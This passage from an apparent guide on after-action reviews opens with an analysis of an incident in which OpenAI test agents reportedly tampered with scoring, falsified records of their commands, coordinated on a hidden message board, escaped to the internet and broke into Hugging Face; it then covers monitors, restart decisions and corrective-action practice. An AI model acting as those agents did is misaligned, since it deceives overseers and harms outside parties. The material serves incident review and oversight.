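An experiment would give better evidence of motive than more reading. OpenAI could give the same tasks to new agents in a much more secure environment, telling half of them that the scorer checks only the flag and the other half that it also reads the transcript. If attempts to tamper with the scoring mostly disappeared in the first group, the stated motive would be much more convincing.

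### Whether the agents altered the records

The reviews also seem to disagree about the evidence itself. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the agents' recorded actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases they found were small tests, such as making a harmless command appear to return the wrong word.

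The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it. The investigators also found no successful change of that kind. They had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so neither review explains the difference. OpenAI could probably settle the matter by showing one of the 96 transcripts alongside what its monitors recorded at the same moment.

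Another weakness is that OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to the software store that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but they cannot rule it out. Records therefore need a copy that agents cannot reach while the test is running. The victim's records are also a useful check, because OpenAI's agents could not have altered any copy kept outside the systems they had entered. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

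### Warnings, notification and disclosure

The third comparison is between the company's duties and its response. A reviewer should start by listing the duties set by law, contracts and the company's own policies. OpenAI's report has a detailed timeline but no deadline for notifying outsiders, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI met its obligations.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
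|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Not stated |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents controlled the software store | Replaced the store and told its developer about the fault |
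| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Resumed cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, as it had not noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI agent | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to the tests | Began stopping them |
| 20 July | Credentials that OpenAI found matched those stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face |
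| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the same day it recognised its connection to the break-in, which is fast, but this was nine days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had discovered the attack and shut the agents out. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also gone to law enforcement. A review should give separate times for detecting the harm, recognising who was responsible and notifying the victim. In this case, nearly all the delay was in the first two.

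Other people also needed to be notified. Agents used exposed credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face and another service, and broke into a customer's test application on a third company's cloud. OpenAI says it worked with affected third parties but gives no dates for most of these contacts.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight may well make the faint signals in May look clearer than they were. But it is a poor explanation for what happened on 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network.

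OpenAI adds that, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance. Some of their own responders had known about it for more than a week. Better detection alone would not have fixed this, so the remedy also has to cover how people pass on such information, as it did with the safety lead's false alarms.

The report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. They may have believed the agents were contained, or lacked the authority to interrupt an important experiment. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* fairly criticizes the report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and an explanation of why staff thought the test could continue would be more useful than further technical detail about the break-in.

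### Deciding whether to resume

The people who investigate an incident should not also decide when testing restarts. If they do, pressure to resume testing can shorten the inquiry, and engineers may play down a fault because admitting it would prolong the pause. Whoever makes the decision needs a written account from the investigators of what is known, what is still unknown and what would happen if the current explanation were wrong.

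When OpenAI restarted on 7 July, its repairs blocked the route it had found, and three early attempts by agents to reach the internet failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI had closed one route without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for others, and the people in charge did not yet know that the agents were cooperating. Tens of thousands of agents were soon running. Restarting with ten agents and someone watching them would have been a much less risky way to test the repairs.

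OpenAI was more cautious after 20 July. It blocked the ExploitGym test entirely, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It now approves restarts one type of work at a time. It also plans to specify who may pause a test, notify outsiders and approve a return to normal.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that another model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs it tested. OpenAI ran these checks itself, on an incident it already understood. Before relying on the monitors, the person approving a restart should ask how often they raise false alarms in ordinary tests, since tired staff may start to dismiss alarms. The monitors should also be tested against attacks their designers have not seen.

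The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports a wider proposal that companies log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A log would have helped here, because anyone deciding on 7 July whether to restart could have seen from the May and June entries that the agents had been finding ways to communicate for weeks.

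## Writing the report and making sure the faults are fixed

People who did not attend the exercise will read the after-action report, some of them months later. They need to know what went wrong, how sure the reviewers are, and who has to change what. Somebody also has to check that the changes happened and that they worked.

### One finding, written out

A finding has six parts. The example is based on the safety lead's silence in the release exercise and adds a hypothetical later step, in which the reviewers looked through the files of the company's last three real launches.

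| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What happened? | The safety lead knew that the hospital-network test often gives false alarms. The chief executive delayed the launch at 14:32 without knowing this |
| Evidence | How do the reviewers know? | The safety lead's briefing, the observer's notes and an interview with the chief executive |
| Cause | Why did it happen? | Not established. The launch form does not ask for a false-alarm rate, and the lead may not have wanted to weaken a warning in front of the head of sales |
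| Consequence | Why does it matter? | The chief executive could not weigh the chance that the result was wrong. Two of the three real launch files have the same gap |
| Confidence | How sure are the reviewers? | High that the information did not arrive, low about the cause |
| Recommendation | What should change? | Give the false-alarm rate to whoever decides, without relying on the safety lead to mention it |

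The reviewers leave the largest customer's cancellation out of the consequence because it came from an adjudicator's guess. They also give separate levels of confidence for the event and its cause. If they wrote only "high confidence", a reader would assume they knew why the lead kept quiet. They don't know, so they recommend something that should help whether the lead was afraid to speak up or never thought to.

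Findings can also record strengths, as FEMA expects its reports to do. In the release exercise, the executives asked for an outside check of the test result without prompting. Recording this makes it less likely that somebody will later delete the rule about outside checks from the launch policy to save time.

### Rewriting "improve communication"

A group tired from a long debrief might well recommend that the company "improve communication between the safety team and the executives". Nobody would object, but a year later it would be impossible to tell whether the company had done it. The corrective action below deals with the same problem.

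| Part | Corrective action |
|---|---|
| Change | The launch form gets a required field for the false-alarm rate of every severe test result |
| Owner | The head of testing, who controls the form |
| Deadline | 31 January. Until then, the chief executive asks for the rate before every launch decision |
| Test | In April, someone from outside the testing team runs a short drill with a different model. The company passes if the chief executive can state the rate before deciding |
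| If the test fails | The action reopens and the reviewers look again at the cause |

The form should accept "unknown" as an answer, or people will make up a number. The owner has to be someone with the power to make the change, which usually rules out committees and junior staff. Procedures also need an owner after the action is finished. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide deck for the nonprofit investor In-Q-Tel, which works with US intelligence agencies, lists who will revise policies over time among the topics that an AI incident policy should cover.

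The test is the part organisations are most likely to leave out. A new field on the form shows that the head of testing did the work, but the chief executive may still sign without reading it, so the drill checks whether the information reaches them.

Reviewers recommend changes, and managers decide whether to make them. A manager may have a good reason to refuse, such as a cheaper remedy that the reviewers did not know about. When a manager refuses, the report should give the reason and the manager's name or role. Otherwise the recommendation tends to stay on the list as "under consideration" until people forget it.

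### HSEEP's improvement plan

American emergency planners put findings and corrective actions in one document. The template is HSEEP's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020). The report gives the findings, and the improvement plan lists the corrective actions in a table in an appendix.

NDLTCA's *Session 23 Handout* (2023), from a North Dakota association of care homes, reproduces the instructions. For each area for improvement, the writer states the gap, lists the relevant plans or laws, and analyses the root cause. The statement of the gap must not contain a recommendation. This rule is useful because people often describe a problem as the absence of their favourite solution. If the report says "The duty team took 40 minutes to reach the engineer" instead of "The duty team has no satellite phone", readers can consider remedies other than a phone, such as a second engineer.

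The improvement plan then gives each issue a corrective action, a responsible organisation, and start and completion dates. It also classifies each action as planning, organisation, equipment, training or exercise. The exercise category needs some care, because a company can respond to an embarrassing exercise by scheduling another one. Repeating the exercise is reasonable after a repair, but it doesn't fix the fault.

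Organisers can hold a separate workshop to agree on the actions after people have read the report. Pushkarewicz (2020), in *Gridex Presentation*, advises them to name a senior leader to coordinate the participants and another person to track the plan, and to be realistic about how many findings fit into one meeting. An AI company with 30 findings would probably do better to assign the five most serious ones properly than to spend a few minutes on each.

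Tennessee's emergency management agency, TEMA, makes its exercise manager responsible for tracking corrective actions. TEMA's *Corrective Action Program* calls for continual reporting on every action until it is complete, and for a system to validate completed actions. The standard table has no column for validation, so an organiser who uses it should add one.

### What banks do after a TIBER-EU test

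The European Central Bank (ECB) asks for more detail after the simulated attacks that banks undergo under its TIBER-EU framework. The red-team testers and the bank's defenders first write their own accounts of the test. The bank's control team, which knew about the test all along, then draws up a remediation plan. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025), the plan must cover the following for every vulnerability:

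- the shortcoming and its root cause
- the proposed measures, their priority and their expected completion
- the staff or functions responsible
- the risk of not carrying out the measures
- where relevant, the risk of carrying them out

One manager owns the whole plan, and each finding has its own owner and a closure date based on how critical it is.

Plans for AI exercises should include the problems a fix might cause, though few would. A stricter filter, for example, may also block legitimate requests from hospital staff. If the plan mentions this risk, whoever tests the fix will know to look for it.

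The ECB wants banks to fix both the fault the testers found and whatever allowed it. If the testers got in through an unpatched system, the bank has to patch that system and, where needed, improve how it patches all the others. An AI company whose safeguard failed on 12 prompts should likewise fix the safeguard and find out why its own tests missed those prompts. If the tests covered only English, for instance, the company's other safeguards probably have the same weakness.

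A bank may decide not to fix a finding immediately if the risk is within its "risk appetite" or the cost would greatly outweigh the benefit, but it has to justify the decision. This is sensible, though it suits AI companies less well when the people at risk are outsiders. A company can decide how much of its own money to risk, but it has a weaker claim to decide how much risk a hospital should accept. When a finding affects outsiders, someone outside the company should at least see the justification.

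Banks have a strong reason to write these plans because supervisors use them to follow up. The ECB (2025) notes that an EU regulation sets technical standards for the closure and remediation stages of the tests that certain financial companies must undergo. An AI company that runs its own exercise usually has no supervisor to follow up on the plan, so its board or an outside reviewer has to do it.

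At the end of a TIBER-EU test of a bank, the authority signs an attestation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the attestation confirms that the test followed the requirements. It does not certify that the bank resisted the attack or has repaired anything. AI companies may soon publish similar certificates, and readers should check whether one refers to the test or to the repairs.

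### Exercise Cygnus

The UK government's 2016 pandemic exercise led to clear findings and a board to act on them, but most of the work was still unfinished when the Covid-19 pandemic began. The main account is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024).

Exercise Cygnus ran for three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from central government, the devolved nations, the health service, local emergency forums and six prisons. They rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The report contained 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the UK's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

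| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A sub-committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu and ordered a programme of work, but the meeting made no reference to the main conclusion. The sub-committee never met again |
| March 2017 | Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| April 2017 | The board's work plan left out three things that the ministers had agreed to consider, including whether non-essential workers should stay at home. It was due for completion in early 2018 |
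| April 2018 | Two ministers wrote that there was "more to do" and promised an update in early 2019 |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board did not meet |
| June 2020 | Of the 22 lessons, 14 were still incomplete |

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". A few months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year. A minister or chief executive in this position should ask which actions have passed a test since the last report, rather than rely on the existence of a board.

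The government explained that it had limited resources and had to move them. From 2018, preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, known as Operation Yellowhammer, took up much of the time of the officials who handled emergencies. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that this work had made the UK "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Witnesses added that the preparations had improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines.

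These benefits were probably real, and a small team facing several emergencies does have to prioritise. But Yellowhammer explains the missing year much better than it explains the missed deadline. In August 2017, the head of the government's emergency secretariat was already warning that the programme lacked resources. The board's work was due to finish in early 2018, and no-deal planning did not grow sharply until later that year. The Inquiry concluded that the board would have been late with or without Yellowhammer. If the government had decided to postpone the work, it could have recorded who accepted the risk and until when.

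How much the 22 lessons would have helped is less clear. Work on social care and protective equipment would have been useful, but the Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic and did not test whether the UK could stop a virus from spreading. Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, came closer to testing that. It concerned MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. The exercise set out 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, but the health department never allocated them to anyone.

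Scientists had a working Covid-19 test by mid-January 2020, four years after Exercise Alice, but the UK had no widespread testing for several months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. The actions from the exercise might not have prevented this, because it dealt with only 50 confirmed cases. The Inquiry believes the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had learned properly from all its past exercises. That seems likely, though nobody can measure how much difference it would have made.

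To prevent a repeat, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* say that each government should publish a report within three months of the end of an exercise and an action plan, naming who will do what, within six, unless national security prevents it. The next big exercise, Pegasus, took place mainly on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Counting from the last of these dates, the report was due by the end of January 2026. The UK Government promises it for winter 2026 in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*.

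A final phase on recovery explains the delay. Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* quotes a minister who told the House of Lords that this phase would follow in summer 2026 and that interim findings were already going into the draft strategy. Using early findings is better than holding them for a polished report. But an organiser can postpone almost any deadline by adding another phase, so it would be safer to count the three months from the end of each phase.

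### CISA's two AI exercises and their playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024 to help write a playbook on how companies and governments should work together during such an incident. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that in the first, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia and worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system.

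The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. Testing the draft first was much better than publishing a plan that nobody had tried. A list of what changed between the draft and the published version, and why, would help readers judge how good the test was, because an unchanged draft would mean either that the draft was excellent or that the exercise was too easy.

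CISA's account of the series covers the test of the draft and does not go into what happened after publication. Some kinds of evidence would show much more than others:

| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Companies endorse the playbook | They don't object to it |
| Companies copy its contacts and steps into their own plans | Someone has read it and adapted it |
| CISA revises it and gives reasons | Someone has found faults and reported them |
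| Players who did not help write it use it in an exercise | Strangers can follow it |
| The record of a real incident shows what a company shared, when, and what others did with it | It helped, or failed to, when it mattered |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would be an obvious case to examine. A reviewer could ask both companies whether anyone opened the playbook that week and, if not, why not. Part of the reason may be how an incident is defined. The definition from the first exercise, quoted in SecurityWeek, covers threats to an AI system, to other systems that it enables or creates, and to information stored on any of them. That does not obviously include an AI agent that attacks somebody else's servers. If the published playbook kept that wording, staff could lose time debating whether it applied.

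CISA has released scenarios from the series, so other organisations can run their own tests. A company could give the same scenario to two similar teams, only one of which has the playbook, and compare how long each takes to send a useful warning to the right people. With only two teams, any difference could easily be due to luck, but the company would at least learn which steps its staff don't understand.

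### What to publish and what to withhold

Secrecy can stop people from fixing faults. England's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court, and first heard of Exercise Alice in 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

Some details do have to stay private, at least for a while. The company can often publish something else that tells readers most of what they need:

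| Withheld | Good reason? | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat the safeguard | Yes, until the fix passes its test, and sometimes longer | The number of attempts and successes, and their severity |
| Names of staff | Usually | Roles |
| A customer's name | Often | The type of customer and the harm |
| The off switch took three hours | Perhaps, until the repair | The fact that it missed its target, then the time once the repair is done |
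| A manager ignored a warning | No, if the only reason is embarrassment | The finding itself |

The owner of a fault should not decide alone whether to withhold it. A security officer can propose redactions, and an outside reviewer who has read the full text can accept them or record an objection. The company may make the final decision about real secrets, but the reviewer should be free to tell readers about any disagreement. Each redaction also needs a review date.

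Readers then have to judge whether the missing material affects the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using confidential information from all four. To help readers judge, it states near the top that, except where it notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

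This is more useful than a page of black bars, which shows only that something is missing. METR also explains that the companies chose which of their confidential information it could publish, but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions after their comments.

METR acknowledges the limits of its statement. It flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls "a subjective judgment call". Companies removed several details that supported its main claims without METR flagging the redactions. METR also admits that wanting to keep good relations with the companies affected which redactions it resisted, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.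 Leaving out claims it cannot defend is ordinary good practice, but "particularly relevant" allows a lot of discretion.

The option to withdraw may matter more than any redaction. Until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave the project without anyone announcing it. Suppose five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left. Readers would see four names and a statement that nothing important was missing, and both would be accurate. There is no sign that this happened, but the statement does not rule it out. METR could make any withdrawal visible next time by naming the participants at the start.

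A company could adapt the statement for its own exercise report and make it more specific. It could write, "We removed 12 prompts and one customer's name. Finding 3 depends partly on the prompts. The outside reviewer has read them and agrees with the finding. No other finding would change." Readers can then see which conclusion they have to take on trust and who vouches for it. If a report has no such statement, readers can set aside every claim without visible evidence and see which conclusions are left.

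### Measures of follow-through, and how to game them

Suppose the company's review leads to 20 corrective actions. A year later, the owners have closed 16 of them. Reviewers have retested 10 of the 16, and eight passed. The most important figure is that only eight of the 20 actions, or 40%, have passed a test, even though the company could truthfully report that it has closed 80% of its actions or that 80% of its retests were successful.

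Any of these measures can mislead if people's bonuses or reputations depend on it:

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions with an owner and a deadline | Choose an owner without any power, or a distant date | Have the owner confirm in writing that they can make the change |
| Share closed on time | Move the deadline, or write easy actions such as "hold a meeting" | Report the original deadlines |
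| Share verified by retest | Drop the hard actions from the list, or warn the team before the test | Keep the original total, and let an outsider choose the date |
| Age of the oldest serious action | Close it and open a similar one, or call it less serious | Keep the first date and rating when the wording changes |
| Share of faults that return in the next exercise | Choose a scenario that avoids them | Include at least one old fault in every new scenario |

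Dropping hard actions is a particularly effective way to inflate the verified share. If the company reclassified five of its untested actions as "accepted risks" and left them out, the share would rise from 40% (8 of 20) to 53% (8 of 15) with no further fixes.

Even an accurate completion percentage counts every action equally, regardless of importance. When Covid-19 arrived, Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus recommendations (64%), but the other eight included expanding social care and making sure that protective masks and other equipment fitted the people wearing them. A report should therefore list the serious unfinished actions by name next to the percentage.

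It also matters who declares an action finished. In a June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked the Inquiry's eighth recommendation as "closed", less than a year after the Inquiry made it. The recommendation asks for a report to Parliament on emergency preparedness at least every three years, so one report cannot show that the government will keep publishing them. The government may have had good grounds to close the item, but it was assessing its own work. According to its page *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), the Cabinet Office has since published a dashboard of the Inquiry's recommendations, which makes such decisions easier for outsiders to question.

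The labels on a tracking list can also mislead. The Inquiry found that officials had used "jargon and euphemism" to disguise unfinished tasks. A word such as "progressing" can describe a task that nobody has worked on for months. To prevent this, a company could allow only four labels: open, done but untested, passed its test, and refused.
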